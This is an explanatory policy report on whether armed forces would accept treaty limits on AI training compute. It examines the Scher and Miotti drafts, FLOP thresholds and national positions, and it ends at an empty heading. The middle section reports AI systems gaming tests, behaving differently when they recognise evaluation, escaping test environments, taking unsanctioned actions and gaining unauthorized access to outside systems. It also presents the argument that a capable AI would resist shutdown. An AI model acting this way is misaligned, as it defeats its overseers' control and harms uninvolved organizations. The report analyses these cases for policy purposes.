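# Would major military powers accept AI training limits that bind their own defense programs?

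## What would a training limit on a defense ministry's AI forbid?

A training limit is a rule that bans training an AI system with more than a stated amount of computation, or requires permission to do so. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have drafted treaties around such limits, and two of the most explicit drafts would bind governments and their armed forces as well as companies. No such limit is in force, but the drafts are specific enough to show what a defense ministry would have to give up and what it could keep.

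### Training, use and the size of a run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these parameters through a training run, in which a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training then shapes the model for particular work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the main component of post-training, reinforcement learning, as the stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, in which customers train a finished model further on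 their own documents.

Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its parameters. An intelligence analyst who pastes a secret report into a model and asks for a summary is using it. If her ministry adjusts the model's parameters using ten years of such reports, so that the model retains their content, the ministry is training it. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had let models process classified data but not be trained on it, and that it now planned to let AI companies train models on such data in accredited data centers.

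The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia H100, the AI chip that treaty drafters use as their unit of hardware, performs about 10^15 operations per second, a 1 followed by 15 zeros. Raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation.

FLOP is a stand-in for capability, which is what people worry about, but it now tracks capability less closely. According to the research group Epoch AI, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training and from synthetic data, which existing rules often don't count.

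A cap on training FLOP is a development-based limit, which restricts what anyone may build, regardless of purpose or owner. A use-based limit restricts what people may do with a system once they have it. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons is use-based. Under it, both armed forces may train models of any size, provided they keep them away from the launch decision. A rule that forbids a defense ministry from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP is development-based. It would apply even if the ministry wanted the model only to schedule truck repairs, but it would not stop the ministry from putting a smaller model in charge of a missile battery.

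Governments already use FLOP thresholds, but for a milder purpose than the treaty drafts, which would forbid training above them. The EU AI Act imposes extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but it does not ban such models, and it exempts military systems entirely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a threshold should serve as a filter to identify models that warrant notification and testing.

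### The thresholds in the Scher draft

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a full treaty text with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states as the initial members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day.

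The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. Post-training has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, mainly to prevent substantial upgrades to powerful existing models. The draft also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to a well-funded university lab's, but it is very small for a defense ministry. A single GB200 NVL72, the rack-sized server that Nvidia sells for large AI models, exceeds the limit, as does every supercomputer.

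The two kinds of threshold are linked by the time a cluster needs to complete a training run. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, and that they do useful work half the time. Each chip then contributes about 10^15 FLOP per second, and sixteen contribute about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The table extends the same calculation to larger runs and to a cluster of 100,000 chips, on the generous assumption that big clusters lose no efficiency.

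| Size of run (FLOP) | Place in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | Cap on post-training | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Cap on all training | 2 years | 2.8 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | Four times the cap | 8 years | 11 hours |
| 10^26 | A hundred times the cap | 200 years | 12 days |

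The largest cluster that can legally go undeclared could therefore reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. A large data center could cross the whole permitted range in a few hours, so the draft requires permanent inspectors at such sites.

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit anyone from training its equal from scratch by the same methods. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the leading models of their day. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they prefer to set the cap too low rather than too high. The newest models exceed it by more. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26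 FLOP, and many used considerably less, but even a run of 10^25 FLOP would be ten times the cap.

### How the drafts reach the armed forces

Article IV of the Scher draft sets the training rules and binds armed forces through the words "each Party," though it does not mention them. Every member state agrees not to conduct training runs above the thresholds and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. A defense ministry is part of the state, so the commitment covers its laboratories as well as its contractors.

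The Technical Body may authorize exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, and the draft names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. National defense is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, so a military exception is conceivable. The head of the Technical Body would have to judge the activity safe, and either the United States or China could veto it. A ministry could not excuse unauthorized training by claiming a harmless purpose, because Article II counts any unauthorized training beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

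The draft's training cap applies to the armed forces, but military sites can get lighter inspection. Article VII lets the Technical Body vary its checks according to a facility's sensitivity for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the commentary that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even at data centers that have nothing to do with AI. They still insist on some way to confirm that no forbidden training is happening there, and they concede that other parties may find the lighter treatment unfair.

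An older proposal, Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have each state prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a ceiling that also starts at 10^24 FLOP. A second clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, whatever the FLOP count. Naming the military removes any doubt about coverage, but the ban on "possession and use" is more consequential for a defense ministry. It would make armed forces switch off the large models they already have, which Scher and colleagues would let states keep running. Between 10^21 FLOP and the ceiling, Miotti's draft is the more lenient, since each state would regulate its own developers and no foreign inspector would have to approve a training run in advance.

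MIRI has also changed who would learn about declared training runs. An earlier version of its text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the monitoring to a new international agency with a 15-seat council. That agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the November 2025 version, inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve each monitored run in writing, and the Technical Body passes information about declared runs to both governments. This suits two powers that trust no one else to do the checking, but it would also require that Beijing receive a report on an American military training run.

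### An imagined ministry applies the rules

Suppose the defense ministry of a large member state wants to run an existing commercial model on its secret networks, fine-tune that model on classified data, and train its own frontier model.

The draft allows the ministry to run the existing model, even one that took a hundred times the ceiling to train. Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so it isn't a training run, and the draft's definitions expressly exclude prompting from the restricted methods. None of the draft's articles restricts weapons or targeting as such, so the ministry could use the model for logistics or choosing targets. Running existing models for defense is already ordinary practice in the United States. Anthropic's Claude was among the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks until a dispute between the company and the department,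 according to Fortune (2026). In February, the department's technology chief told AI executives that he wanted frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems (Kyiv Post, *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*).

The restrictions apply to the ministry's chips. The ministry must declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days, including its location and the type and number of its chips, and accept continuous checks that the chips are only running models, not training them. If the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance of this, the ministry must turn the chips off. Except in emergencies, it must also give 14 days' notice and get the Technical Body's approval before moving the chips to another base. It is not always clear which data centers count as the ministry's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that US defense and intelligence agencies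 run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks, so some of the sensitive sites would belong to a company.

Fine-tuning on classified data could fall under any of the three regimes, depending on the size of the run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than 100,000 books. Many fine-tuning runs would stay below that and need no permission, although the cluster might still be monitored. Reinforcement learning would reach 10^22 FLOP sooner because the model makes many attempts at each task. The articles have no rule for adding up successive small runs on the same model, so negotiators would have to add one.

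For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which are monitored, the ministry must hand over its training code for review, give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to all the training data, and wait for the American and Chinese inspectors to sign off. Scher and colleagues anticipated that some of this data would be classified, so staff may view classified data only with logging and protections against copying, and inspectors may not take storage devices out of the building. The Technical Body may also demand copies of the model during and after training, and a model fine-tuned on intelligence reports can retain some of their contents. Article XIII bars other states from access to the model unless its owner agrees, but the international staff could still test it. A ministry that takes secrecy seriously would probably keep every classified run below 10^22 FLOP or forgo it. The draft bans any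 post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.

The ministry could not train the new frontier model. At DeepSeek-R1's scale, training would take four times the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and at the scale of the larger 2026 models it would take far more. The ministry could still train a model from scratch below the ceiling, but only with both inspectors' approval and with techniques on an approved list. It could also build specialized systems, since the draft permits research on particular applications that does not advance general abilities.

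How much the ministry would lose under the ban depends on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of today's 10^26 runs in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer protect anyone from models of that strength. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computation does not by itself halt progress, because better data and algorithms continue to raise performance. The Scher draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, including in a defense ministry's laboratories. These restrictions may be harder to enforce than the FLOP ceiling, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a large facility. *backslashN's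 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's low computation figures bad news for any agreement that relies on watching big clusters, though a reply pointed out that the company's largest models may have used more.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon. They write that the political will does not yet exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Their appendix outlines a gradual route. Governments would first make promises about use, such as a pledge not to strike first at power grids or hospitals with AI-driven cyberattacks. They would then share confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs. They would wait until the third stage to start negotiating the cap on training, which would deprive a defense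 ministry of its frontier model.

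## Does the danger depend on who owns the AI?

The Scher draft would forbid a defense ministry to train a frontier model even if the ministry were careful, lawful and well guarded. The case for this does not rest on distrust of armies. It rests on a claim about how AI systems acquire goals, which safety advocates think holds for every builder. Their argument has four steps:

1. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI system the goals its builders intend.
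2. A capable enough system with other goals could escape its builders' control, and they might never regain it.
3. Ownership changes neither fact.
4. A military program exempt from a training limit therefore carries the same risk as a company's program of the same scale.

Scher and colleagues support the first step by describing how training works. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so engineers do not write in a goal as they would write a rule into ordinary software. Nobody can yet tell from the parameters how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Different goals can also earn the same score. A model rewarded for making a program pass its tests may learn to write good programs or to exploit loopholes in the tests, and developers have caught models exploiting such loopholes.

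The second step is that a system cannot achieve anything once someone shuts it off, so a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. Scher and colleagues think such a system could cause human extinction, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that ignores human survival.

The third step extends the conclusion to armed forces. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A defense laboratory would use much the same methods and chips as a company, and often the same contractors. Legal authority over a model's developers doesn't help a government understand the model's parameters.

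### Could a treaty exempt a trusted builder?

The idea of a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international project that could train above the cap, circulated alongside Miotti's treaty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks.) Opponents raised a dilemma that applies equally to a national military program.

If the cap is low enough that somewhat larger runs are safe, there is no safety reason to refuse them, and every state with an important project, whether a cancer drug or a missile-warning system, will want to exceed it. If the cap is set where nobody can be sure that a larger run is safe, the consortium or the army can't be sure either, and an exemption only decides who takes the risk on everyone's behalf. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend politically. Governments may accept that exceeding the cap is too dangerous for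 anyone, but few would accept that a rival may exceed it because the rival is more responsible.

The dilemma holds if danger depends only on the size of the training run. It weakens if the builder's skill also matters, because a careful builder could then safely attempt some runs that a careless one could not. Governments license nuclear reactors on that basis, but operators have to show that they can keep a reactor under control, and being an army doesn't show that. An army could in principle also qualify under the Scher draft's exceptions, but no one knows how to demonstrate control of a model that large.

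### How well developers controlled their models in 2026

Developers judge a model's behavior largely by testing it, so a model that recognizes a test can give them a misleading result. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2, a Claude model it released in November, for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Claude models Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from Anthropic's own report and criticizes the company for not saying how much those choices changed, or in which direction. Awareness could make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves better under observation, or less safe, if it treats the test as a harmless game and takes liberties it would not take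 elsewhere.

Several AI failures that came to light in 2026 affected real organizations. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the cyber skills of Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic separately found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. After these disclosures, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low."

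These findings support the first premise better than the second. Leading developers cannot yet make their models reliably do what they intend, but none of these cases involved a system that people could not stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the July escape hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about more capable agents with similar goals, which he thinks could hijack computers across the entire internet within six to twelve months.

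The Claude models in these cyber tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The results are therefore less representative of everyday use, but they may be more representative of military use, because an armed force that wanted a model for offensive cyber operations would presumably remove the same safeguards.

### Would an army control its models better?

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI differ between builders because they "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it." He thinks whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier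 Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

If Amodei is right, the third premise is too strong, because a builder's conduct matters. But that would justify a military exemption only if armed forces behaved more carefully than companies. Armed forces might be better at preventing misuse and theft, and those risks do depend on who owns the AI.

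Anthropic already applies different safeguards against misuse to different customers. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos. Dangerous abilities may be safer with a disciplined army than with the general public, but a government can also misuse an obedient AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to object to.

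An army may also be better at preventing theft. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without its owner's precautions, so theft from a careful program can create several careless ones. IFP wants the Department of War and the intelligence agencies to help develop security guidelines for protecting parameters, and to test them in a government facility. Anthropic's own protection needed work. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

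Isolated networks could make escape harder too, since a model with no path to the internet has fewer systems to attack. But a simple mistake can break that isolation. In Anthropic's four cases, a configuration error had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. An army also has little use for a frontier model whose output never leaves the network. Once officers connect it to intelligence feeds or weapons, or act on its advice, it can affect events outside the network.

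Secrecy protects a model from thieves, but it also makes failures harder to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Even a company looking for failures missed one for seven months, and it might have taken longer to find it if it had not been preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator.

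A classified program could give cleared evaluators similar access, but far fewer people could check their conclusions. Its managers might also hesitate to report a failure that would delay the program. Civilian safety work is partly secret too. Defense One's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Companies could not learn from a military laboratory's classified failures, although the laboratory could learn from the failures they publish.

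Armed forces have their own reasons to want AI that follows orders, which might make them careful. But none of this evidence shows that a military would control a frontier model better than a company would, and exempting militaries on safety grounds would require such evidence.

Even if military AI programs were safer than company ones, exempting them might still be unsafe, because every party to a treaty could use the exemption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's program had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and military discipline halved it. If four states each ran such a military program and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. The programs would probably share some weaknesses, which would lower the combined figure somewhat, but one unusually careful army would not make a general exemption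 safe.

### Doubts about the danger, and the case for getting there first

Some critics reject the warnings about loss of control. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) treats Anthropic's talk of existential risk as marketing and argues that slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies already leading it. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump called the premise of Amodei's September essay a "sick conspiracy."

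AI researchers are divided on the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. IFP considers loss of control plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. It notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup in capability growth, although Anthropic's own measurements showed one.

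A company's commercial motive doesn't make its warnings false, and the UK institute has no models to sell. But if loss of control is not a serious danger, the argument for binding armed forces is much weaker. The remaining dangers would be mostly misuse and theft, and a government could reasonably regulate companies to prevent those while trusting its own military.

Other people accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that a responsible state must build it first. Anthropic has argued that responsibility should lie with democratically elected governments, because powerful AI could let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression that now depends on human enforcers. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) recommended ways to keep the US and allied lead as large as possible. Amodei opposes a halt for a similar reason.

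This argument is mainly about what a government would do with an AI that obeys it. An elected government might use such an AI far better than a dictatorship would, but that doesn't make the AI easier to control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh a country's industry, energy and alliances.

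A lead could still help if its holder used the time to make AI safer. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it will probably require an agreement with China.

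Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. So even someone who thinks a careful American program would be dangerous may want one if the alternative is a Chinese program. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The argument that AI is dangerous no matter who owns it therefore supports a limit on everyone much better than it supports one state stopping alone.

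### Would the 2026 calls to slow down bind governments?

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and IFP later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories warned that AI could speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

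The open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, recognizes that countries as well as companies face pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't say whether a slowdown would cover their armed forces. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

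Amodei published the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
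- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The first two steps bind companies. The third could reach military programs, but Amodei's outline of it doesn't mention them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race. State lawmakers who led the drafting of three AI safety laws also directed their demands at companies, calling on the frontier labs to work together on pacing in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

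The second part, published in November, proposes legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development, including limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei starts from the risk assessments that Anthropic has long advocated for commercially released models, which would not include a model that a defense ministry trained for its own use. His June essay proposes a rule for armed forces, that autonomous weapons should be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. That rule covers how AI is used, so a ministry could follow it while training a model of any size.

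In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would fail if the United States or China could move its training into a defense laboratory, so Amodei's condition seems to imply a limit on military AI training, though his published steps do not state one.

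People outside the companies' leadership have made broader demands. More than 50,000 people signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The text, which the Center for AI Safety reprinted in its newsletter, contains no exemption for governments. Lifland goes further by listing the Scher draft among the agreements he wants Washington to try to negotiate with Beijing. The draft's training cap would apply to both countries' armed forces.

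## Why do defense establishments refuse limits on their own AI?

No government has publicly offered another a treaty that would cap military training runs, so no defense ministry has had to accept or reject one. Defense establishments have rejected several related limits, including a voluntary pause in training, a supplier's conditions on the use of its models, and a ban on autonomous weapons. They have also stayed outside civilian AI laws. Only some of the reasons they gave would still apply if every major power accepted the same limit.

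### What American officials have refused

The first AI limit the Pentagon refused was close to a training limit. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all key actors. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the pause at an intelligence conference that May. "No," he said. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community."

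*Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Sherman opposed a pause because he thought it risked ceding the lead in AI to China or Russia. He assumed those countries would keep going, and said that the United States applied AI responsibly and they did not. The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects under way in early 2021, including navigation, targeting and maintenance systems. All of them predated GPT-4, and a pause on training stronger models would not have stopped them, so Sherman was defending future systems more than current ones.

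In an AI strategy memorandum signed on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which speed wins (Department of War, 2026). He told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its builders and users intend. Hegseth did not estimate either risk or describe what an imperfectly aligned system might do.

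His orders followed from that judgment. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war." He wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He set up seven fast-moving projects, one of which develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law.

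The department buys its frontier models from companies, so a training limit would affect it first through its suppliers. Once companies could no longer train larger models, the supply of newer models for the department to install within 30 days would slow or stop. Hegseth also lists computing power first among America's advantages over other militaries, and a cap on computation would make that advantage less valuable. But he only compares moving fast with moving slowly while adversaries press ahead, and does not consider what the United States should do if they agreed to slow down too.

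The memorandum also directs the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which was the issue in its dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing agreements. He told Pirate Wires that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," including planning missile and bomb strikes. By February 2026, Anthropic still insisted on restricting fully autonomous targeting and domestic surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon objected that military operations need tools without built-in limitations, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that month.

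Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed. The Pentagon said Anthropic's terms infringed on the military's authority and declared the company a threat to the US supply chain, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). A federal judge in California struck down that designation in August as retaliation, and a second case was still before an appeals court in Washington in September. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google, by contrast, had agreed to "all lawful use" and, according to The Information, to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

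This quarrel is limited evidence of how defense officials would respond to a treaty on training. Anthropic was a private company trying to restrict how a government used its models. The Scher draft would let the armed forces use any permitted model for any lawful purpose, and its limits on training would come from a treaty their own government had signed. An official could reject Anthropic's terms and still accept the treaty, although nothing Michael has said suggests that he would.

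Michael has little sympathy for the safety case. In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, warned in a widely read post that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." At a defense industry conference, Michael called such talk a "doom loop" and grouped it with fear of data centers and of change. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could deal with the harms.

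Two days later Amodei published his call to slow down. Politico, and then the Hungarian newspaper Népszava in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), reported Air Force Secretary Troy Meink's reply. Meink said that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably one of the most important tasks for the United States, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country must not lose. The Pentagon was making the argument Sherman had made three years earlier, that America's adversaries would gain ground if it slowed down.

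People outside the Pentagon and in both parties share this view. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that when AI workers asked for a slowdown in the summer, people inside and outside the Trump administration answered "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at about six months. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026 that AI was a race like the nuclear race, and that it really mattered who reached the most capable AI first.

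The White House has taken the same position on regulation. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security considerations but refused to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation." On September 29 he signed another order, directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence."

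Trump's September order told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but did not change its legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. The accord that technology executives, including Amodei, signed alongside the order was voluntary (The News International, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

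The order therefore does not commit Washington to building AI that is smarter than humans at everything. But an American official who understands "superintelligence" in the order's sense would take a proposed ban on it to be a ban on AI in general. Treaty drafters can avoid that confusion by stating the limit in FLOP.

### China, Russia and India

Chinese diplomats speak more favorably of limits, but mostly support limits on use. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018, they said that China would support a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, then specified that it should cover only their use, which would leave development legal. They also defined the weapons very narrowly in a position paper that year. A system had to be lethal, operate with no human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded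 human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it.

China's main statement on regulating military AI is its December 2021 position paper. The paper urges all states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also calls on them to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people can suspend a system at any time, and restrain their own AI research and development. The last request comes closest to a training limit, but it includes no threshold or inspectors, so each state would decide for itself what restraint meant. The paper also assumes that countries will go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defense.

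China's military plans call for more AI. The 2019 defense white paper says war is moving toward "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese military's term for fighting that uses AI in sensors, command and weapons. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for faster integration of mechanized, networked and intelligentized forces. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan called for faster work on unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and on defenses against them.

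Some Chinese military writers expect that AI will eventually make combat decisions too fast for people to keep up. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described this view in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), attributing it to Chen Hanghui of the army's command college. An officer who expects this would be reluctant to accept limits on AI. Still, much of what Chinese planners want, such as drones that recognize targets or coordinate in groups, can run on models trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP. A training cap would interfere more with AI for high-level planning and cyber operations than with the drone programs.

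The United States and China have recently been reluctant to sign even loose principles. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible use, but neither of them did. Their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons shows that they can still agree on a specific restriction on use.

Russia resists almost any new rules. In a 2017 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats argued that no working examples of such weapons yet existed, that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and that nobody could cleanly separate civilian from military autonomy. They did not want arms control to deprive people of the civilian benefits of autonomous technology. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only two votes in the UN General Assembly against a resolution on military AI, which mainly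 asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

Russia's point about civilian and military technology is a good objection to a ban on military AI, because the same image-recognition model can sort parcels or find tanks. It is a much weaker objection to a training limit, since an inspector who counts FLOP doesn't need to know what the model is for. Russia might oppose a FLOP cap anyway. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, although he added that he did not want anyone to monopolize it and that Russia would share what it learned.

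In 2023, India joined Russia in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that did little more than request a report. Indian diplomats have argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the subject belongs in the existing UN talks in Geneva. Those talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a result.

### How European law leaves armed forces out

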